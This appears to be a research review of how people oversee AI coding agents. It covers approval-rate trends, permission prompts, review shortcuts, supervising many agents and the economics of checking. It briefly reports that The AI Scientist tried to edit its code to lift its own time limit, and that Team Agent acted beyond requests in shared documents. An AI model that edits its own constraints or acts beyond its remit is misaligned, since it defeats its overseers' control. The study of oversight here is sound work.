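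Agents' tasks don't seem to have become easier. Yu and colleagues found no fall in the median size of agents' pull requests. Pinna and colleagues found that both Devin and Copilot moved towards building new features, which people merge less often than documentation (66% against 82%).

### Better code or less reading

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that they could rely on the agents more. A growing backlog may have delayed reviews and pushed reviewers towards approval. Or reviewers may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals, which the researchers call reflexive habituation. They favour habituation under a growing workload, but say they can't rule out that reviewers had learned to rely on the agents.

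Their main reason is that the same reviewers who approved more also commented less. Reviewers whose approval rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose approval barely changed wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that someone who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely.

That argument is weak, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent also has some reason to check its work less. Better code also gives even an attentive reviewer less to criticise, so the reviewers whose agents improved most would show both changes most strongly.

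The agents' code would not have to improve much to explain the whole rise in approvals. Between the halves, the share of reviews that did not approve fell from 69.9% to 63.2%, or by about a tenth. Equally careful reviewers could produce that change if agents gave them a reason to withhold approval a tenth less often. Yu and colleagues point out that four of the agents received updates during 2025, but their study did not measure code quality. Even perfectly separating experience from the date would not show whether the code had improved, because reviewers who also direct an agent may learn to give it better instructions and so receive better code.

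The longer waits are little help in telling which explanation is right, because how long a reviewer waited had almost no relation to whether she approved (the average correlation was 0.08, which could easily be chance).

These projects are public, so independent reviewers could still supply the missing evidence by re-checking what each person approved early and late. More faults in the later approvals would be good evidence that their checking had weakened.

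### Records that show no decline

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that human review of agents' pull requests on GitHub became more common, a trend they describe as the opposite of habituation. They collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In May 2025, people merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes.

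This is a change in coverage. Yu and colleagues studied only reviewed changes, so their data excludes pull requests merged without review. People could have been reviewing more changes while reading each one less carefully.

Growth in coverage could even look like habituation. Suppose a reviewer looks only at the 20 riskiest changes and approves six of them, or 30%. If she then also reviews and approves two routine changes that her project would once have merged unseen, her approval rate rises to 36% (8 of 22) and her comments per review fall, though she treats the risky changes exactly as before. Projects do seem to have skipped review selectively. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests skipped review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. However, the AIDev records end in July 2025, and most of the growth in coverage may have come later, so it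 can explain at most part of the rise.

The coverage trend also has weaknesses. It combines data from all projects, and the typical project merged almost nothing unreviewed in any month, so coverage fell in only a minority of projects. Agarwal and colleagues also show that the measured amount of review can depend on who counts as a reviewer. On average across projects, the only person in the discussion of 40.1% of agents' pull requests was the one who had put the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but much less if she counts as the author checking her own work. The typical time before a merge grew from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, but, like the longer waits among the 400 reviewers, this doesn't show that reviewers read the code carefully.

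Corrections during coding sessions have held steady as well. In *SWE-chat*, which covers sessions from January to September 2026, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. That rate stayed fairly constant even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

This is also a trend over calendar time. The number of projects contributing sessions grew from 205 in April to 707 in September, so cautious newcomers could hide a decline among people who had been there from the start. A steady rate of objections also doesn't show that users kept checking at the same rate. If agents made fewer mistakes while users objected as often, the users may have become more demanding.

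Merge rates show no consistent trend either. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports that Devin's merge rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, but finds no clear trend for the other agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that rates fluctuate from quarter to quarter. Merge rates are also ambiguous in the same way as approval rates.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. This difference doesn't show whether reviewers check less as they gain experience, because they could start out stricter with agents and still relax over time.

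### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Approving a command is a smaller decision than approving a finished change, and a developer may be asked to approve dozens of commands a day. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, which it took as a sign that many users approve them without thinking.

Reviewers may well check less as they gain experience, but the 97% approval rate doesn't prove it. Most prompts ask about ordinary commands, such as running a test or listing files, which a careful user should accept. If one command in 500 were seriously harmful, a user who rejected only the harmful commands would approve 99.8% of prompts, while a user who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. These two users can't be reliably distinguished by their overall approval rates. The company's planted-command experiment, in which testers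 stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is much better evidence of inattention.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users don't accept whatever appears on the screen, though a rejection may only be a request for revision. Users in SWE-chat also seem to pay attention at this stage. The agent's request to leave planning and begin work makes up 0.1% of its tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts.

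Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is almost as broad because a Python script can delete files or send data. Separately, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

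A standing rule definitely reduces how much a reviewer checks, because she decides once, in advance, and no longer judges each command the rule covers. She may have considered that decision carefully, or she may have wanted the prompts to stop.

The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but that share can rise without any individual becoming more permissive at that time. If 45 of 100 active users have a rule and ten of those without one stop using the product, the share becomes 45 out of 90, or 50%. The share would also tend to grow as users stay longer, even if each new user behaved just like the last, because someone who writes a rule in her first month and never deletes it counts in every later month.

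The figure for bypassed prompts counts sessions, so somebody who starts 20 a day affects it far more than somebody who starts one. Later figures will also reflect Anthropic's decision in August to make automated checking the default for many users.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's autonomy study, from February 2026, comes closer to the question because it arranges Claude Code sessions by how much each user had already used the product. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The share of sessions that ran with no manual approval rose gradually from roughly 20% among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

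Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons must be following the work to some extent.

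The increase in interruptions is only partial evidence of attention. A user who must approve every action can stop the agent by refusing. Once she turns off the approval prompts, she has to interrupt it instead. Unprompted turns may also run longer, which gives her more time to step in. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Even at 9%, users let about nine turns out of ten run without interruption, and the logs don't show whether they watched those turns and were satisfied or weren't watching.

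The results for new and experienced users also come partly from different people. To reach 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in mid-February, a user had to start about five a day. Such users may have been readier to trust an agent from the beginning, and those who disliked its work may have given up early. The same problem arises where prolific reviewers fill the last tenths. Tracking only the people who eventually reached 750 sessions, from their first session onwards, would show how much of the rise took place within individuals. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so anyone who preferred fewer prompts had to change a setting. Some of the rise may reflect users discovering that setting.

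Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that staff intervened less partly because the agent needed less correction. But Anthropic used its own model to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and the figures don't measure whether staff missed a larger share of the remaining errors.

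A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It doesn't update the approval and interruption rates, but it measures how people and the agent divide decisions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not experience with the agent, so a tax accountant may be an expert in her first session. A model rated expertise partly on what users asked the agent to verify, so the group that got the most actions from each prompt was partly defined by asking for better checks.

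### Is there one trend?

Approving commands and reviewing code are separate habits, so one can decline without the other. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to report approving more actions without looking closely, so they weren't compensating with closer checks at the approval prompt. But 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

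Wu and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't show that anyone's habits changed. Their survey does make it risky to treat Claude Code's permission statistics as evidence about the 400 reviewers on GitHub, or vice versa. Someone may accept every command because she plans to read the finished code.

The strongest evidence is for a change in what people choose to look at. Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without asking, and a growing share of users have standing rules, although nobody has shown how much of either trend comes from individuals changing their behavior. On GitHub, repeat reviewers of agents' code gave approval in a larger share of their reviews and wrote fewer comments over seven months in 2025. The rise in approvals was modest, and repeated rounds on the same change may account for some of it. Over a longer period, though, GitHub users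 left far fewer of agents' changes entirely unreviewed. It is still unknown whether individual reviewers catch a smaller share of errors after months with an agent, because none of these studies tested the same people's detection rate early and late.

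## What do overseers do when they stop checking every output?

Overseers who read less of an agent's work often put their effort instead into writing instructions, agreeing on plans, running tests, undoing unwanted actions and keeping track of several agents at once. Most of this work doesn't appear in GitHub's records of approvals and comments. Interviews and fieldwork show what these tasks involve, and usage data from OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how common they have become.

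### Effort before the run

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but they rarely watched the agent in real time.

Some overseers put a lot of work into the limits on their agents. One kept adding to a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another called his file of standing instructions "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. Others accepted the default settings, and one used an agent another team had set up, so he didn't choose the underlying model. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did once it started.

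Planning often resembled a negotiation, with developers asking the agent why it had proposed two classes where one might do, or why it had arranged the folders in a certain way. When one agent kept misunderstanding what was needed, the developer wrote the crucial code himself and let the agent build the rest around it. Another developer, who used a chain of agents, wrote a specification, had one agent research the problem, questioned that agent until he was satisfied, then had a last agent write the prompt that started the coding.

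One developer said it was too slow to "watch, understand, critique every outcome", so he "pivoted" to settling a series of documents before the agent wrote any code. These were, in order, the product requirements, the technical specification, the interface design, and a full implementation plan. He still actively oversaw the agent, but did so before the run. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers interviewed each developer only once, so they can't tell how many others made the same move.

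Good planning can make up for weaker checking by reducing the number of errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 30 get through. If better instructions halve the errors to 50, reviewers need to catch only 40% to let the same number through. Nobody has measured whether planning has an effect that large. A limit such as a deny list can also protect a file when nobody is watching, if the agent obeys it.

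Planning doesn't replace everything that reading did. The developer who read every line of serious software did so partly because colleagues rely on him in meetings to know exactly how the code works. A good plan and a passing test may give him working code, but they won't prepare him to explain it.

Most runs lasted between a few dozen seconds and a minute, too short to need much watching. Developers noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a run that went on unusually long. Two said that redirecting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting wastes little time when a run lasts a minute but much more when it lasts an hour, and one developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour his agent began doing things he hadn't asked for.

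### Four shortcuts in reviewing finished work

The developers talked most about post hoc review, and they found it hard. One who wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out code she hadn't written. Asking the agent to fix a fault gave developers more to read, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope.

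Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. They read the plan closely, corrected it, and paid little attention to what happened between the plan and the result. This catches a bad approach early but fails when the agent departs from the plan or fills a gap in it badly. Passi and Singh give an example from The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. A plan to "run the experiment within the time limit" would have looked fine.

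Developers often relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One had the agent run agreed tests and show him the results, which were easier to review than the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as "a complete black box". That condition is very demanding because the tests would have to capture everything the product's designers wanted. A third developer gave an example of what tests might miss. He asks for a route from X to Y with a stop at T, and expects the software to let users set how long the stop lasts. If the agent misses that and writes a test that only checks whether the route passes through T, the code will pass the test even though both are wrong.

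Developers also skimmed. They glanced at the names of new functions, the agent's summary of its changes or a few important files, and asked about anything that looked odd. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change to check whether the main parts were connected properly. Skimming works for faults visible at that level, such as an unnecessary function or a missing file. It fails when the fault is a small detail inside something that looks normal, or when the agent's summary or diagram leaves out the faulty part.

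The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the overseer didn't know well. A developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier used an agent to release a feature written in it. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he said, adding that he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". Even after reading all the code, he couldn't judge it well for himself. This is probably the riskiest of the four shortcuts, because the reviewer relies on the agent most where he is least able to notice its mistakes.

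For unfamiliar work, another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. But if they always fail on the same tasks, both will be wrong 10% of the time and the second agent adds nothing. Using the same prompt makes shared errors more likely, since both agents may misread the same ambiguous sentence.

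Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because no developer can examine everything an agent does. That seems fair, but combining the shortcuts helps less than it appears to, because if the agent misunderstands the task, its plan, tests and summary may all reflect the same mistake. A developer who wrote the tests herself, or who compares the plan with what the customer asked for, is much more likely to notice it.

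### A plausible graph with the wrong labels

Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how a quick check can work well and still miss a serious fault. In one task, an agent had to label moments in a fruit fly's walk as "stance", when a leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. Software had already recorded the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent had to convert these positions into speeds, smooth out the jitter and label a leg as swinging whenever its speed exceeded a cutoff. It also had to use a second file, which marked when the fly was walking, to leave out frames in which the fly was grooming or standing still.

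The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right front legs rather than following the agent's every step. In a walking fly these legs alternate, so if the two lines rose and fell together, he would know at once that something had gone wrong. He also liked a fixed cutoff because he could see it as a line on the graph. A trained classifier might label the legs just as well, but he would have found its decisions harder to inspect.

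The graph did not help with another fault he described. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs without errors, the legs still alternate, and the graph looks plausible.

Most of the shifted labels would still be right. Suppose a leg spends ten frames on the ground and then five in the air. After a one-frame shift, only the frames where the leg lifts off or lands have the wrong label, which is two frames in every 15. Someone spot-checking a few random frames could easily miss this, but a study of exactly when legs leave the ground would get every liftoff wrong by one frame. Comparing the labels with the video at a few liftoffs would be a much better check. As in the case where one fly's speed was used for the whole group,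 the reviewer has to know which part of the method matters.

The laboratory also found that preparation adds work and expense. Its researchers debated whether to give agents a short prompt, with only the goal, the data and the desired output, or a long one that added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt, but it processed more text and so cost more to run, and somebody had to write the long prompt. Similarly, one of the developers at Microsoft couldn't tell in advance when guiding the agent would take more effort than it saved.

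The laboratory was testing agents, so its researchers designed the tasks themselves and had time to investigate a suspicious result. Scientists who use an agent for new research won't have a correct answer to compare its output with, and will probably find such faults harder to catch.

### Letting an agent earn its autonomy

Much of an overseer's work is deciding what an agent may do without asking. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes this work at Google, where more than 20 teams used an experimental agent called Team Agent over five months. It joined their group chats, scheduled meetings, filed bug reports and summarised discussions, often without being asked. In June and July 2026, researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

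Many of them thought the agent had too much freedom from the start. One compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power only after doing them well. Another complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". He suggested that a team first see how well the agent follows explicit requests before letting it act on its own initiative.

Some teams imposed such a trial period themselves. One treated the agent as a new employee and confined it to low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another kept it in what a member called "walled garden" situations. These limits let the teams learn how reliable the agent was where mistakes would do little harm, without reducing how much they checked it.

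An agent's abilities are so uneven that success at one task may be poor evidence about another. Team Agent found a software fault by a route that one user thought no human would have tried. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently without taking into account that executives don't handle them. A person that good at debugging would rarely make that mistake. It therefore makes more sense to extend an agent's permissions one task at a time than for all tasks at once.

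Users also struggled to tell whether a correction had worked. One told the agent to stop responding so much, and it agreed, but she couldn't see whether or where it had stored the instruction.

The agent created clean-up work too. It once compared several versions of some documents, mistook the differences for contradictions and left comments throughout. Developers found a stream of notifications the next morning and had to work out that nothing was wrong. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into new documents that nobody wanted or opened. The shared software had no easy way to isolate or reverse everything an agent had done, so people had to find and undo its mistakes themselves.

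More worryingly, people sometimes stopped paying attention because the agent was there. Nobody had decided to hand requests for help over to it, but one interviewee said that when the agent reacted to one in the group chat, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, though the agent was "not helping me at all".

The case for earned autonomy is sensible, but it rests on what these 17 interviewees wanted. The researchers didn't compare teams that gave the agent autonomy gradually with teams that gave it all at once, and they didn't measure errors. Four of the interviewees had used the agent for only a week. Giving an agent autonomy gradually may make people more willing to use it without making them better at catching its mistakes.

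### Supervising several agents at once

Developers who run many agents for hours can't oversee them the way the Microsoft group oversaw its one-minute tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this way of working is among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two at once.

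These figures are based on each person's busiest moment, so someone who ran five agents at once for 31 seconds counts the same as someone who did so all week. That makes them a much better measure of how many people have tried working this way than of how often they do it.

Running times are a better measure of how much an overseer would have to watch. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents working for 2.5 hours in total, all of which that person could, in principle, have watched in a working day. An employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work a day, or almost nine hours for each hour of an eight-hour day. Such an employee must rely on summaries, tests or samples.

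People are also handing over larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex customers who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Some of that increase could come from people making more requests. If 2% of requests are that large, the chance of making at least one rises from 18% for someone who makes ten requests to 55% for someone who makes 40. But the increase is so steep that larger requests probably account for much of it.

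Users tended to make their largest request first and smaller ones afterwards. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. This is consistent with people delegating a large task, looking at the result and then asking for refinements, though the usage data can't show how closely they looked.

Users also began to reuse more of their preparation. Codex users can save instructions and tools for a recurring task as a "skill", which the agent applies whenever the task comes up. The share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills come with the product, so not all of this growth reflects instructions that users wrote themselves. With a saved skill, people don't have to explain the task each time, but the agent repeats any mistake in the instructions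 until somebody corrects it.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that the heaviest users' role is shifting towards delegation, supervision and integration. Their evidence for delegation is strong, but their evidence for supervision is much weaker because the study measures what agents did and not whether anyone checked it. OpenAI's staff also face no limits on their use of Codex and know it unusually well, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people at other companies work.

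### How much work is managing agents?

Anthropic has tried to measure its employees' work managing agents. In August 2026, agents employees were directing interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week and leave no time to act on it.

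Wilmers and colleagues found that employees responded with "meta-work", which includes monitoring sequences of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that meta-work in the study grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The 22% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how much of their time employees spend managing agents. Sessions vary in length, and much of the working day happens outside them. The share could double without any increase in management. Suppose an employee has 100 sessions a month, and ten of them are for meta-work. If agents become able to do more in each session, she might need only 35 sessions for the work that used to take 90. Her ten meta-work sessions would then be 22% of the new total of 45.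 The rise is still good evidence that managing agents has become a larger part of how these employees use Claude, but it doesn't measure how many more hours they spend on it or how many errors they catch.

The study also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, which is just as hard to interpret. The person might have been reading the agent's last answer carefully, dealing with another agent or eating lunch. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That omission is important for oversight because a company that treats all waiting as waste will count careful reading as a delay.

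Some employees' jobs have changed almost entirely. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team that used to write short pieces of text for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. After AI took over the writing in spring 2026, the team began writing prompts for Claude and tests of how well it performs, so its members now shape and judge a system's writing in general.

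Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, finds that the most valuable uses often involved changing people's roles and workplaces around AI. These companies are Anthropic's customers, and a reorganisation that makes AI more valuable to them does not necessarily make anyone better at checking its work.

The share of sessions spent debugging, by contrast, fell by nearly half over seven months in Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code, while people turned more to running software, analysing data and writing documents. Like a rising approval rate, this decline could mean either that agents make fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them.

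### Which tasks shrink, grow or appear

In the table, the rows that give two figures or a percentage decrease show measured changes over time. The other rows give people's descriptions of their work.

| Task | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading all the agent's code | Shrinks for some developers, who rely on plans, test results and skimming | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| Debugging with an agent | Shrinks by nearly half as a share of sessions over seven months | Claude Code sessions studied by Anthropic |
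| Writing specifications and agreeing plans | Grows for at least one developer, who found checking every step too slow | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| Using saved instructions for recurring tasks | Grows from 5.4% to 26.6% of weekly Codex users | Usage data from Johnston and colleagues |
| Building tools to track agents and monitoring their work | Grows from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions | Wilmers and colleagues' study, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez |
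| Coordinating five or more agents at once | Appears among 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI, but is rare elsewhere | Usage data from Johnston and colleagues |
| Checking that an agent followed a sound method | Appears when researchers delegate the analysis as well as the calculation | Fieldwork by Passi and Singh |
| Deciding which powers an agent has earned | Appears in teams that set their own trial period | Interviews in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* |
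| Undoing an agent's unrequested work | Appears when an agent acts on its own initiative in shared documents and chats | Interviews in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* |

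## When is it reasonable to check an agent less?

Checking an agent less is reasonable when the time a check takes is worth more than the losses it is likely to prevent. A good agent's work rarely needs correcting, and reviewers have other things to do. Trust calibration means matching reliance on an agent to its reliability, so it should lead people to check a good agent less. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* described doing roughly this, reading high-stakes work more closely and checking less after repeated success. But an agent's good record often justifies less trust than it seems to, and the effort a reviewer saves by checking less may be worth far less than what her employer loses as a result.

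### What one check is worth

A check is worth making when:

p × d × L > c

Checking an output is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the output contains a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss averted by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs contain a harmful error, a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, and each check takes $5 of her time. A check then saves $4 on average if an error would cost $500, which is less than the check costs, but it saves $400 on average if an error would cost $50,000.

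*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar rule in a mathematical model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI. In this model, a worker who catches an error has to redo the task, which takes time and may also go wrong, so L is smaller than the full loss. She also chooses how hard to check. She finds the obvious errors in the first minute and fewer in later minutes, so she should stop when another minute would cost more than it saves. In the $500 case, a $5 check is a waste, but a $1 skim that catches 30% of errors saves $1.50.

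### What a clean record shows

The rule depends on p, which nobody knows exactly. A track record helps to estimate it. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of n outputs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3/n

After 300 outputs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of producing 300 clean outputs. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 outputs are too few to establish that.

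Whether 300 is enough depends on the loss. The table keeps d at 80% and c at $5.

| Loss from one error | Value of a check if p is 1% | Checking stops paying when p is below | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $4 | 1.25% | 240 |
| $5,000 | $40 | 0.125% | 2,400 |
| $50,000 | $400 | 0.0125% | 24,000 |

A reviewer who handles 50 outputs a day would need 480 working days to review 24,000. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the number of outputs needed to about 38,000.

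The upper bound is a cautious standard. Someone who only wants to minimise average cost should use her best estimate of p instead. If she started out treating every failure rate as equally likely, her estimate after n clean outputs would be about 1/n, and 8,000 clean outputs would be enough for the $50,000 case. Good evidence from similar agents could reduce that number further. Even so, a few weeks of trouble-free work can justify skipping checks when mistakes are cheap, but expensive mistakes require a much longer record.

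### How a clean record can mislead

These numbers hold only if reviewers would have noticed every failure. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* missed small but important errors when they read a log of an agent's steps, so a record with no reported failures may still contain some. If reviewers catch only a share d of errors, n outputs in which they found none show only that p × d is below 3/n.

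The value of a check is p × d × L, so d cancels out if the same reviewers will do the future checking. In the $50,000 case, they need 30,000 apparently clean outputs to justify stopping, whether they catch 80% of errors or 14%. If a reviewer never catches anything, any agent she checks will have a perfect record. The company would lose nothing by stopping her checks, as the rule implies, but the agent may be making errors every day, and the company needs a better way of checking. Detection may also get worse as the agent improves, because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare faults (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

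A long record may also contain little evidence about the tasks that matter. Suppose an agent has handled 24,000 refunds without a failure, but only 300 of them were for more than $10,000. If large refunds are harder to get right, the bound on their failure rate is 1%, not 0.0125%. An update to the agent creates a similar problem, because the old record comes from the earlier version. The company may not know the agent was updated, as may have happened with the interviewing agent Zara.

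Failures also tend to come in groups. An agent that misreads an instruction may repeat the mistake on every task that uses that instruction. If outputs come in batches of 100 that succeed or fail together, 24,000 outputs amount to only 240 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.25%, a hundred times higher than if every output were independent.

When people stop checking an agent's outputs, they also stop learning whether it is still safe not to check. Suppose an error costs $5,000, the agent fails on 0.05% of outputs, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. A check then saves only $2 on average, so the company reasonably reviews just one output in 50. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, the agent will produce about 6,250 outputs, on average, before reviewers catch the first error. By then it will have made about 62 errors, costing over $300,000. With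 no sampling, the company would have to wait until a failure became visible some other way. A sampled check is therefore worth more than p × d × L suggests, because it also helps the company decide whether to check later outputs.

### Whose costs and losses count?

Under this rule, the same check can be worthwhile for an employer but not for the reviewer who does it. Take the output where an error would cost the company $50,000 and a check saves it $400 on average. The check takes effort that the reviewer values at $5. She expects a missed error to reduce her bonus by $500, so the check is worth only $4 to her, and she skips it. Her trust in the agent may be perfectly calibrated to her own costs, and she hasn't misjudged the agent or stopped paying attention.

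Conversely, a reviewer who is paid by the hour and blamed for every mistake may check much more than the company would want.

Huang and colleagues show that this difference in interests is enough for AI to make an employer worse off, even if workers are rational and know exactly how reliable the AI is. In the model, a slightly better AI can lead a worker to switch from doing the work herself to delegating it without checking the result. Workers who are poor at finding errors are most at risk because they gain little from checking.

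Huang and colleagues illustrated the model with a clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician working alone got every finding right in 44.7% of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. Together they got 39.5%, in about a third less time than the clinician alone. Under the model, this is because the clinician detected only an estimated 9.3% of the AI's errors. But the pair got 15 cases right and the AI alone got 14, so the estimate depends on a difference of one case. The example shows how to use the model but is very weak evidence that it is true.

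A company could pay reviewers for accurate work, but this gets more expensive as the agent improves. With p at 1% and d at 80%, a check raises the chance that the final output is right by only 0.8 percentage points. A bonus for each correct output would have to exceed $625 to make $5 of effort worthwhile for the reviewer, and almost every output would earn it. The company would pay over $600 for a check that saves it $400. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to be ten times larger.

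Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the paradox could lead a company to delay adopting a better AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays only for measured accuracy, not just simple bonuses, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

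Their solution is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and a reviewer who checks catches 80% of them, a bonus of just over $125 per catch makes the $5 check worthwhile for the reviewer. The expected payment stays at about $5 per output, however good the agent becomes. This only works if reviewers can't tell planted errors from ordinary work. In the model, reviewers also care only about pay and effort, which is too pessimistic about many professionals.

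### The recruiters who had a better AI

The best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people try less is in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The paper begins with a version of the checking rule. A recruiter can make an effort and be certain of the right decision, or follow the AI without effort. She makes the effort only if the AI's chance of being wrong is high enough to justify it.

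A better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a reviewer considers the effort of checking equal to a fifth of the value of a right decision. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If it is wrong 15% of the time, she follows it without checking and makes mistakes in 15% of cases.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They judged only whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a known right answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

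Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without an AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told those with an AI how good it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and those with an AI used it on eight of them. The main results cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect.

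| AI received | Seconds per application | Recruiters' correct decisions | AI's correct decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% | – |
| Lower quality | 30.2 | 75.4% | 75% |
| Higher quality | 18.8 | 74.4% | 85% |
| Perfect | 18.8 | 84.8% | 100% |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the gap comes from the worse AI slowing people down. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, didn't differ reliably.

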